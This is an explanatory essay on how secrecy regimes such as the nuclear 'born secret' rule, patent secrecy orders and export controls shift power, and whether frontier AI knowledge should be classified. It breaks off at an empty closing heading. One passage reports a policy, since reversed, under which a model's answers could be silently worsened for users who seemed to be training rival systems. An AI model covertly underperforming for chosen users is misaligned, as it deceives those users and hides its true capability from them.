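# Secrecy Rules for Dangerous Technologies and Who Gains Power from Them

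## What a secrecy regime is and what kinds of power it can shift

A secrecy regime is a standing set of rules on who may know, publish, build or export something, with penalties for breaking them. Governments have set up such regimes for several technologies whose spread could kill many people or weaken a state's defenses. The United States created one for knowledge of nuclear weapons in 1946. For much of the Cold War, it also restricted the export of strong encryption, which keeps messages unreadable to eavesdroppers. Since the 1990s it has controlled who may handle certain dangerous pathogens.

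Every secrecy regime gives insiders access to some knowledge or capability and denies it to outsiders. The usual justification is safety, since a weapon held by fewer parties is less likely to go off by accident or reach an enemy. Critics reply that a weapon or method is worth more to its holder when rivals lack it, so a safety rule can also concentrate power. Here, concentrating power means reducing the number of parties who can use a capability, decide who else may have it, or check those who have it.

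Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. Some writers want governments to classify the knowledge behind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, or to take over the firms that build them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the American company Anthropic, and the company withdrew both models for all users. How far such a measure concentrates power depends a good deal on its legal form, because the forms differ in who decides, whom they bind and how they end.

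### Ordinary classification

When a government classifies information, it restricts access to people who have a security clearance and need the information. Lauren Harper pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification* that classification in the United States rests almost entirely on presidential orders, with nuclear information the main exception. A president can therefore rewrite most of the rules without Congress.

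President Barack Obama set the US rules for classifying national security information in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order lets the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they designate classify information if they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do and the information concerns a listed subject, such as cryptology or weapons of mass destruction. The expected harm determines the level, which is Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

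The important limit for private science is that the order covers only information the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned. A chemist who works alone on private money therefore falls outside it, whatever she discovers. But a federal contractor or grantee must protect any finding that seems to need classification until the agency rules on it, which the agency must do within 30 days.

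Classification of this kind expires after ten years by default, though the classifier can extend the term to 25. Longer terms are allowed for the identities of confidential human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

### The born-secret rule

Congress took another route for nuclear knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data, and the 1954 act that replaced it supplied the definition still in use. As the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) reproduces it, the term covers "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

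- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
- "the production of special nuclear material", which means plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and other materials that the regulator adds;
- "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy".

Data that officials have declassified drop out. The last item brings civilian power plants under the same heading as bombs.

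Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret", or "born classified", because it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private person using public sources. The classification specialist Arvin Quist stressed in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that nobody has to stamp the information and the government need not own it. In theory, a physicist without a clearance could originate Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. The rule's reach had practical effects in March 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that then ran the US nuclear program, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted the sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 already-printed copies.

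Breaking the rule can bring a fine or prison. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the offense requires intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to commit the offense. The government did this in 1979 against the magazine *The Progressive* and won a temporary prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication that US courts rarely allow.

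Current practice is milder than the doctrine. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD is Restricted Data, and FRD and TFNI are categories derived from it) lets the Department of Energy classify new information only if it fits the definition of Restricted Data and its release would pose "undue risk" to the nation's security. The department's director of classification weighs, among other things, how widely known the information already is and what the public would gain from it, and cannot classify it if significant doubt remains. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify privately generated information, and the decision must be in writing, with a public notice. The first such decision, on June 26, 2001, concerned a laser method of separating isotopes. Quist, writing about an earlier version of these rules, doubted that the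 Atomic Energy Act leaves officials this much discretion.

Restricted Data has no expiry date. The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* requires officials to review it continuously and to release whatever they can without "undue risk". If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree to the release, and the president settles any dispute.

### Secrecy orders

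A secrecy order bars an inventor from disclosing a patent application and delays the patent. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents shows sensitive private applications to the defense agencies. If an agency head thinks disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner must issue the order. An applicant who publishes anyway can lose the application and any claim against the government based on it.

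The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it annually without limit. During a declared national emergency, orders need no renewal and last until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's emergency of December 1950 exempted secrecy orders from renewal until March 1979, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

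An inventor may appeal a secrecy order to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but a petition to lift the order is more direct. The USPTO passes the petition to a defense agency, which decides it. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) estimates about five such petitions a year. Steven Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024.

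### Export controls

An export control requires a government license before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners. For most civilian technology, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes the list of controlled items and grants the licenses. It can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. An essay in the Harvard Law Review's online series describes the June 2026 order to Anthropic as one of these letters, sent in secret and without warning. The essay also notes that lawyers have not settled whether a model's reply to a foreigner's prompt is an export.

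Export controls apply to sharing technology with people as well as to shipping goods. The Code of Federal Regulations treats any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, an engineer in Ohio who shows a controlled design to a visiting foreign colleague has exported it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains that US permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose. Fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, needs no license, and the Bureau's rules do not cover publicly available technology.

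Unlike classification, export controls leave Americans free to share controlled knowledge with one another. The controls have no fixed term and end when the bureau drops an item from the list or withdraws a letter.

### Funding conditions and private withholding

A government can attach conditions to research funding. President Ronald Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985, told agencies to classify federally funded fundamental research where national security required control, and otherwise to leave it open. Since 2012, biology has had an intermediate arrangement in which federal agencies review the life-science projects they fund for dual-use research, meaning work done for legitimate ends whose results could also cause harm. An institution that ignores the conditions can lose its grants. The conditions bind only those who take the money, and they end when the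 grant ends or the agency rewrites them.

Secrecy can also begin with the people who made the discovery. In 1940 physicists in the United States held back papers on nuclear fission because they feared a German bomb. Leo Szilard of Columbia University was among the first to do so. Quist recounts that they first approached a government committee, where an admiral attending as an observer told them that the government would do nothing and that they should impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. By June they had a committee that reviewed fission papers before publication.

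A company has the same choice. An AI developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with enough computers can run it. Or it can keep the weights secret, sell only the model's answers, and reserve its strongest model for trusted partners, organizations it has chosen to receive the model before the public does or in place of the public. Contracts and trade-secret law bind its staff and customers. The company can end the secrecy at will, and a rival can end it by discovering the same thing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), published ten days before the Anthropic letter, sets out a policy of collaboration with the private sector, which on paper leaves release decisions to the companies.

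Washington combined these forms differently for nuclear weapons, encryption and pathogens:

| Regime | Start | Main legal form | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1946 (Atomic Energy Act) | Born-secret rule, with clearances for access | Other states building the bomb |
| Cryptographic | 1951 (Invention Secrecy Act); 1976 (Arms Export Control Act) | Secrecy orders on patents; export licenses | Foreign governments and criminals hiding messages from US agencies |
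| Pathogen | 1997 (rules on transfers of listed pathogens); 2012 (dual-use research policy) | Registration of laboratories; conditions on federal funding | Theft, accident, or misuse of published methods |

### Four kinds of power

People who argue over whether secrecy concentrates power often mean different things by "power". At least four kinds need separate names, because a secrecy rule can increase one and reduce another.

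The power to know is access to information, and the power to build or use is the ability to do something with it. A person can easily have one without the other. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public sources, but he had no plutonium to build it. Someone who pays for a chatbot, by contrast, can use the model but can't see its weights.

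The power to admit is the ability to decide who else gets access. The Atomic Energy Commission gained much of this power in April 1955, when it began issuing permits that let companies see Restricted Data for civilian business. The Commerce Department used the same power on June 26, 2026. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter that lifted the license requirement on one of the two models, Claude Mythos 5, for the organizations named in an annex, so the annex determined who could use the model.

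Secrecy can let the people who hold secrets escape scrutiny, because outsiders cannot examine their conduct. Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and the Department of Energy's rules repeat the ban for nuclear secrets. But an outsider who suspects a breach cannot see the document that would prove it. Secrecy orders had even less outside supervision, at least in their first decades. The House committee found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate.

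Suppose three chemical firms know how to make a new explosive that is cheap enough for mining and powerful enough to worry the police. They sell it to forty mines. Each firm picks its own customers, so a mine that one firm refuses can try the other two.

The legislature could respond by limiting use to five mines and letting a board of nine choose them, with members drawn from nearby towns, the unions, the police and both main parties. The board would publish its reasons, and a court could overrule it on appeal. The number of users would fall from forty to five, but nine people would share a decision that three firms used to make separately.

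Or the legislature could hand the list of customers to a single minister, who keeps it secret and can strike off any mine at a day's notice. Suppose this minister is generous and approves a hundred mines. Use has spread, but the power to admit has shrunk from three parties to one, and nobody can inspect how the minister uses it. The mines have the explosive only while they stay in favor, so their managers will hesitate to criticize the government. Neither rule changes who has the power to know, since the three firms keep the formula under both. Counting only the users would make the board's rule look like the more concentrating of the two and would miss most of the power the minister had gained.

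### Outsiders stop, holders go on

Most safety rules of this kind keep something from outsiders while its holders go on using it, which does much to explain why people quarrel over them. The United States kept building bombs using data it forbade others to publish. The House committee observed that a contractor under a secrecy order could still make its invention and sell it to the government. The physicists' silence worked this way too. One paper they withheld reported measurements showing that graphite would work very well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. The American program went ahead with graphite. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and spent the war short of the heavy water they used instead.

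Few people would wish that German physicists had read the paper, and a defender of secrecy can fairly say that secrecy was meant to create this asymmetry. But secrecy gives an advantage to whoever holds the secret, whatever they later do with it. The advantage is large when there is only one holder and outsiders have no other route to the capability, and small when there are many rival holders or when outsiders can soon work it out for themselves.

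Some rules bind the holders as well. A laboratory that keeps a listed pathogen must register and submit to inspection, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids all member states, including the great powers, to make or keep biological weapons. A ban without exceptions gives nobody a privileged position so long as everyone obeys it. If one party cheats, it becomes the only holder because the treaty has disarmed the rest. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built a very large biological weapons program.

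## The view that secrecy hands power to those inside it

Critics of secrecy object that outsiders must stop working on a dangerous technology while those who already hold it continue. They argue that someone has to decide who else gets access, and that well-connected people usually get it. Outsiders cannot check whether the danger is real, so they cannot challenge the rules, which stay in force after the danger has passed. Critics conclude that secrecy moves power to the state and the firms it chooses.

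Several writers have made parts of this argument. The German sociologist Max Weber described official secrecy as a source of bureaucratic power in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a US senator who chaired a federal commission on government secrecy, built on Weber in the commission's 1997 report and in his book *Secrecy* (1998). Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made an early AI version of the argument in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which opposed licenses for powerful models.

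The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They oppose "nonproliferation", by which they mean any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licenses to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models. These policies do more than keep information secret, but they are still secrecy regimes.

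### The holders are exempt

Weber thought officials owed much of their power to knowing more than the people they served. He wrote that a political master, whether a king, a parliament or the whole people, faces the trained official as a dilettante faces an expert. Officials widen this gap by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Even an absolute monarch could be at this disadvantage. Weber noted that the Prussian bureaucracy ignored Frederick the Great's decrees to abolish serfdom.

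Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap in AI. If only a few companies have the expertise to develop the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, called this a "permissioned frontier" in a July 2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He complained that the universities whose research made today's models possible can barely use the most advanced ones, and that scientists must join one of a handful of secretive laboratories to work on them.

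A defender of secrecy can reply that somebody will hold the capability in any case, and that without secrecy the most reckless people may hold it. A careful laboratory tests a dangerous method before using it, but a criminal gang may not, so publishing the method shifts power toward the people with the least restraint. Weber accepted part of this argument, since he thought armies and diplomats had to hide some things from hostile states.

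Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that open models risk releasing one. But they worry more about people who use AI for their own ends, including terrorists and exploitative businesses, and they think society can defend itself better against such people if powerful AI is widely available. They recommend promoting open models cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

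Settling the dispute between the critics and their opponents would require knowing how long a secret kept others out and what everyone who had the capability did with it. Knowing only how long it lasted isn't enough, because a secret that leaks within months gives its holder a brief advantage and the public brief protection, while one that lasts for decades may give a great deal of both.

### Access depends on discretion

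Officials can describe a dangerous technology in a rule more easily than they can describe a trustworthy person, so they often decide case by case who gets access. Critics expect these decisions to favor people already close to the government.

Weber wrote that a modern office applies general rules, whereas older forms of authority ran on "individual privileges and bestowals of favor". By that standard, a list of approved firms without published criteria belongs to the older type. Moynihan described government as "a kind of market" in which agencies hoard secrets and share them only in exchange for other agencies' secrets, in a passage from his book that the newsletter of AFIO, an association of former US intelligence officers, reprinted in 1999. On that account, an outsider with no secrets to trade would not be given any.

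Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) applies this kind of criticism to the White House's June 2026 order on AI. Under the order, the government and the developers together choose the trusted partners that get early access to the most capable models. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners keep their access, and by early November the White House had not published the framework that was to supply the details. The essay mentions a law firm that advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection. It argues that large firms confident of their influence may prefer this kind of discretion to comprehensive regulation.

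Konwinski objects to private discretion as well. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems, then reversed it after researchers criticized it. Konwinski granted that many AI company leaders are thoughtful people facing hard problems, but he criticized Anthropic for assuming "the decision was theirs to make".

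Discretion over who gets access isn't necessarily favoritism, though. Published criteria could show a spy how to qualify for access, and some firms are close to the government because they do the most relevant work. If a model finds a flaw in an operating system, the company that maintains the system should be told first, regardless of how much it lobbies.

The best evidence would be a record of all applications for access, including those officials refused. The critics would have a strong case if officials refused firms without connections more often than equally qualified firms with them, though that case would weaken if rejected applicants could appeal and sometimes won. But governments seldom publish refusals, so historians often have to work from the names of the firms that got contracts.

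### Outsiders cannot test the danger

Moynihan's main idea was that secrecy is a form of regulation. Pacific Standard's *Secrecy, Surveillance, and Misinformation* quotes the opening of his 1998 book, where he wrote that government regulation generally prescribes what citizens may do in domestic affairs and what they may know in foreign affairs.

Americans had ways to hold ordinary regulators to account. A 1935 law made the government publish its regulations in the Federal Register and, as Moynihan recounted in his *Chairman's Foreword* to the commission's report, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 let citizens question them and go to court. A factory owner who thinks a safety rule exaggerates a danger can therefore read the rule and sue, but someone affected by a secrecy rule may not even know it exists. For this reason, Moynihan called secrecy the "ultimate mode" of regulation.

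Weber thought officials defended secrecy far beyond the areas where their work required it, and fought parliament's attempts to investigate because an ill-informed parliament is a weak one. Translations differ in how sinister they make the motive sound. Harper's *Weber* (2009) gives it as "a pure lust for power", but the German, *sicherem Machtinstinkt*, is closer to "a sure instinct for power". On that reading, officials need not be greedy or corrupt to behave this way. They only need to protect their office, as most officials will.

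Moynihan offered some evidence that officials keep too much secret. He quoted Senator John Kerry, who had reviewed thousands of pages of classified files on missing American soldiers. Kerry thought that at most a couple of hundred pages still mattered to national security, and that officials had often used classification to hide politically embarrassing information. This is one senator's estimate about old files, and a page that was harmless in 1993 may have been dangerous when officials classified it.

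Outsiders would struggle to test the danger of AI even if governments published everything. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are forecasters' personal judgments, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Konwinski argues, more practically, that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and that AI needs the same criticism.

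However, publishing proof of a danger can itself be dangerous. For example, proof that a model can guide someone through making a pathogen may reveal the instructions. Even when the public can't check a claim, legislators, judges and outside scientists with clearances could examine the evidence and report only their conclusion. Weber would have doubted that this was enough, since such reviewers often depend on the officials for what they see.

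One could test his doubt by counting how often reviewers with access overruled the officials. According to the House committee, no court had overruled officials on a patent secrecy order as of 1980. Once governments declassify their reasons, one could also compare the danger they claimed with what they knew at the time.

### The rules outlast the danger

Moynihan's commission wrote in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) that the secrecy system "simply will not let go". The government then held more than 1.5 billion classified pages that were over 25 years old. The commission attributed this mainly to incentives. An agency gains little by releasing old papers and has more urgent work, and hardly anyone holds it to account for keeping them secret. The archivists and historians who care most about the papers have no power to release them.

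Rules made in a hurry can last just as long. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Moynihan's observation that much of the American secrecy system took shape in under eleven weeks in 1917, while Congress debated the Espionage Act. Weber thought an established bureaucracy was among the hardest social structures to destroy, because its officials share an interest in preserving it and the public cannot easily do without it.

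In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls on AI to last and spread. They note that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear nonproliferation system every few years, but AI will not be the last digital technology with both useful and dangerous applications. They fear that each new one would bring new controls until the government had permanently expanded its power over what people can build, publish and research. They ask whether supporters of strict controls would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict researchers' travel, and where those supporters would stop.

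An old secrecy rule may still be needed, because a sound bomb design from the 1950s could still destroy a city. Governments do sometimes relax these rules, as the same essay acknowledges in describing how US courts and officials rolled back controls on encryption. The commission proposed a statute under which most secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency recertified them, and nearly all after thirty. Moynihan and Senator Jesse Helms introduced a bill based on the proposal in 1997, but Congress did not pass it.

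The two most important dates for any rule are when outsiders could first get the knowledge another way and when the government lifted the restriction. Long gaps between these dates across many rules would support the critics. If governments usually lifted restrictions soon after the knowledge spread, the critics would have only a few bad cases to rely on.

### Power moves to the state and its chosen firms

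Critics who agree that secrecy concentrates power disagree about who gains it. Moynihan thought the president and the agencies did. Fukuyama's *The American Way of Secrecy* quotes Moynihan's view that secrecy lets a "constitutionally weak executive" bypass the legislature. In a passage that the sociologist Kieran Healy quotes in *Official Secrets* (2006), Weber similarly wrote that the party in office protects itself by monopolizing official secrets and eventually takes over all the powers of the state, unless there is an effective separation of powers.

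But Weber also doubted that officials could dominate business. He thought a company knows its field better than a ministry does, because it loses money when it makes mistakes, and that a secret is safer in a company's books than in public files. If that holds for AI, a government that tries to control the technology through a few favored developers may come to depend on them. The Just Security essay predicts that the White House will gain leverage over the industry and the leading firms will gain protection from competitors.

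Narayanan and Kapoor picture control over AI as a ladder, with governments at the top, followed by the companies that develop models, the companies that build applications on them, the organizations that deploy those applications, and the users. Nonproliferation moves control up the ladder. They think this is dangerous as well as undemocratic, because many applications would rely on the same few models and share their flaws, much as the same worms infected computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A leak of one model's weights would also do more damage in a society that had relied on secrecy and neglected its other defenses.

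They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. That includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find their security flaws before attackers do. They still held this position in November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense, and they expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available.

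If capable models stay widely available whatever governments do, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, secrecy cannot concentrate much power for long. They answer that a government determined to make nonproliferation work would have to respond to each leak with stricter controls, until it was licensing models and deciding what research could be published. In their view, the enforcement concentrates power even if the secret gets out. This is a prediction about how governments behave, and the retreat on encryption counts against it. It can be tested by looking at what governments did when their controls began to leak.

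Cost may also explain much of the concentration that critics blame on secrecy. Konwinski says that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars and that enough computing power is scarce, so only a few organizations could build one even if every method were public. He proposes a research commons with its own large computers, funded by public and philanthropic money, but admits that it would not match the budgets of the biggest laboratories. Separating the two causes would require finding an expensive technology that a government once kept secret and then opened, and checking whether more firms entered the field. If hardly any did, secrecy was probably not what had kept them out.

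## The view that the most dangerous AI knowledge should be classified

Supporters of classification argue that some AI knowledge could cause harm that nobody could repair. If a published method lets one person kill millions, society can't learn from the accident and improve its rules, as it did with cars and medicines. Nobody can withdraw the method either, because thousands of computers will have copies. A government can vet and watch a few hundred people who share a secret, but not everyone with an internet connection. Many supporters admit that secrecy gives more power to those few hundred people, or to the government watching them. They think this is justified for a small class of knowledge, though they disagree about which knowledge belongs in it and who should keep it.

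### Why one misuse could be enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

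Bostrom asks readers to imagine that in 1933 Leo Szilard had discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. With such a simple recipe, any angry person could destroy a city. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment. At one in a million, a world of eight billion people contains about 8,000 such people, while a group of 1,000 scientists very probably contains none, even before any vetting.

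Yet Bostrom doubts that anyone could keep the recipe secret for long. His imaginary Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to stay silent without explaining why, and explaining spreads the recipe. If the government closed the physics departments, physicists would guess the reason and some would talk. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. He concludes that censorship is "at best a stopgap measure".

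A stopgap can still give people time to build defenses. Bostrom advises slowing research that makes destruction cheaper and speeding up research that protects people. For example, he would discourage work on laser methods of enriching uranium. In biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that other laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Few organizations would then have the equipment, even if the knowledge stayed public.

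Bostrom looks to surveillance and global governance for lasting protection. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software reviews the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. He uses the scenario to show what stopping every attempt might require, and does not say whether the system would be worth the danger of tyranny. His argument therefore supports delaying dangerous knowledge more strongly than classifying it.

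### What the proposals would lock away

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for secrecy in AI in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He worried most about theft by China. A thief could copy a future model's weights as a single file and run the model without its safety restrictions. Aschenbrenner also wanted to protect "algorithmic secrets", the technical discoveries that make training more effective. Protecting these seemed more urgent to him because researchers were already making the discoveries that later models would depend on. He thought keeping them secret could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power.

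Aschenbrenner estimated that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough. He proposed that all research staff hold security clearances, work in secure rooms, and accept constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Data centers would have no outside network connection, several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency or a similar body would keep testing the defenses. He cited a security expert who thought a private effort would probably fail against China's top spies, and that only "more or less, a government project" could cut the chance of theft below 10 percent.

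He forecast that American laboratories would lead by years if they kept their secrets, but would otherwise leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He later had a stake in people taking such forecasts seriously, since he made the essay the investment thesis of a $1.5 billion hedge fund, according to a profile in *Fortune* (Goldman, 2025). More recently, Scher (2026) estimated in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that outsiders relying on open-source work would be perhaps several months behind the frontier, which suggests that secrecy gains less time. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organization whose researchers want governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

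Scher wrote an earlier legal study, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), with Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. They consider a law that would let agencies classify the scientific discoveries behind better models, whether made in government, a company or a university. Scientists could publish their findings only after the government declassified them. A separate licensing system would control the training and release of models. Mark and Scher call both policies sound but do not say which findings officials should classify.

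Some proponents of classification think secrecy about ideas may matter more for AI than it did for bombs. A bomb designer still needs materials that are nearly impossible to buy, but someone who knows how to build a better AI model can at least start on a personal computer. They acknowledge that this also makes secrecy harder to enforce.

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 computing operations, somewhat less than developers used for several notable models of 2025. Existing models would stay in use. The draft also restricts four kinds of research:

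- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to train models outside monitored data centers;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international technical body would label each restricted activity either "prohibited" or "controlled" (allowed under monitoring). No member state could conduct, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

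Scher and Abecassis's team would restrict research because a limit on computing power would not be enough by itself. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a project that needs 8,100 chips today would need 100 in four years. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including personal ones.

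Unlike nuclear secrecy, the draft would also bind those who already hold the knowledge. But the two leading states would still gain power. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and would see its code and data. The technical body would also pass everything it learned to both governments.

### How anyone would check

The plan is easier to enforce because there are few experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to building frontier models. Officials from the two countries would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Whistleblowers could claim asylum for themselves and their families.

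In the later paper, Scher lists 28 possible methods, including software that watches employees' computers, reviews of research before publication, lie detectors and sting operations. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

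The proposal's weak point is that some discoveries take little equipment. Scher cites a finding that developers could have made about half the technical advances in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so advancing the state of the art would still take larger clusters, which inspectors could detect more easily.

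Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of the research. Someone with a capable model and a hidden data center would then need few colleagues who might talk. The argument that a few holders are easy to watch depends on those holders being people, so it weakens as software replaces them.

### Weights that may already be secret

The government may not need a new law to restrict some models. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model able to explain how to build a nuclear weapon could already fall under the Atomic Energy Act. The born-secret rule could apply even if the model had pieced the information together from public sources. If training leaves such information in a model's weights and the public can extract it, the weights, or perhaps only the part that holds the information, might be Restricted Data from that moment.

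Zhang and Henderson would treat open and closed models differently. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only an answer that revealed a weapons secret would be Restricted Data. A company that publishes the weights cannot do this reliably, because users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. One firm could therefore sell access to a model while another broke the law by publishing an equally capable one. Such a rule would help companies that keep their weights private, which is the kind of concentration Konwinski complained about.

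A prosecutor would also have to prove the intent or knowledge that the act requires. In the 1979 *Progressive* case, the judge largely inferred this from the danger of the information. Zhang and Henderson add that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risks from AI could strengthen the government's case. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer to publish fewer warnings, which would leave outsiders less able to judge the danger.

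Their distinction between open and closed models is weaker than it looks, because they concede that safeguards added after training are "fairly porous". The Department of Energy's rules also make the result less automatic, because officials would still have to decide that the information needs protection. In any case, the act covers nuclear secrets, not recipes for pathogens, hacking methods or general training techniques.

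Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure for testing models. They note that a handful of large laboratories can settle such questions with officials in private, but smaller developers will need a process open to them. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if an ordinary person's chatbot can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to intervene at a later stage.

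### Whether courts would allow it

Classifying AI research more broadly would take an act of Congress, according to Mark and Scher, because courts now expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. They doubt that a president could instead use the Defense Production Act to keep research or model weights from the public, since Congress wrote it to increase the supply of goods critical to national defense.

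Even a clear statute would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. They expect less protection for weights, which instruct a machine and mean almost nothing to a human reader. An appeals court drew a similar line in the *Bernstein* encryption case, though its ruling is not binding nationwide. The government would then find weights easier to restrict than ideas, even though ideas can leak in a conversation.

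A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified Defense Department study. In Mark and Scher's reading, classifying a paper becomes a restraint only when the government enforces the classification.

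Mark and Scher think a ban on publication could survive in court if the government had hard evidence about the research. In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to what nuclear bombs had already done. In 2025 Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI, so they want Congress to write provisions into the statute that would justify a restraint. They do not draft these provisions, and the hardest part of the legal test to meet is probably that the harm be "immediate". Any harm from a paper that makes training cheaper would come through models that other people build later. Step-by-step instructions for a weapon would fit the test far better.

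Licenses for releasing models are more likely to survive a court challenge. Courts allow some licensing of speech if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher also cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue by analogy that the government could restrict a model that might help someone make a biological weapon before anyone had made one.

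Slow rulemaking is another problem. A major federal rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days or more in public comment, and 90 days in a final review. Collecting information from companies in a standard form can require another approval that takes up to 208 days. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt both licensing and classification from parts of these procedures. They say reckless AI development is a greater threat than hurried rules. But Moynihan distinguished secrecy from ordinary regulation because secrecy lacks protections such as public comment, so the exemption would remove a check on officials to save time.

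### The reply on power

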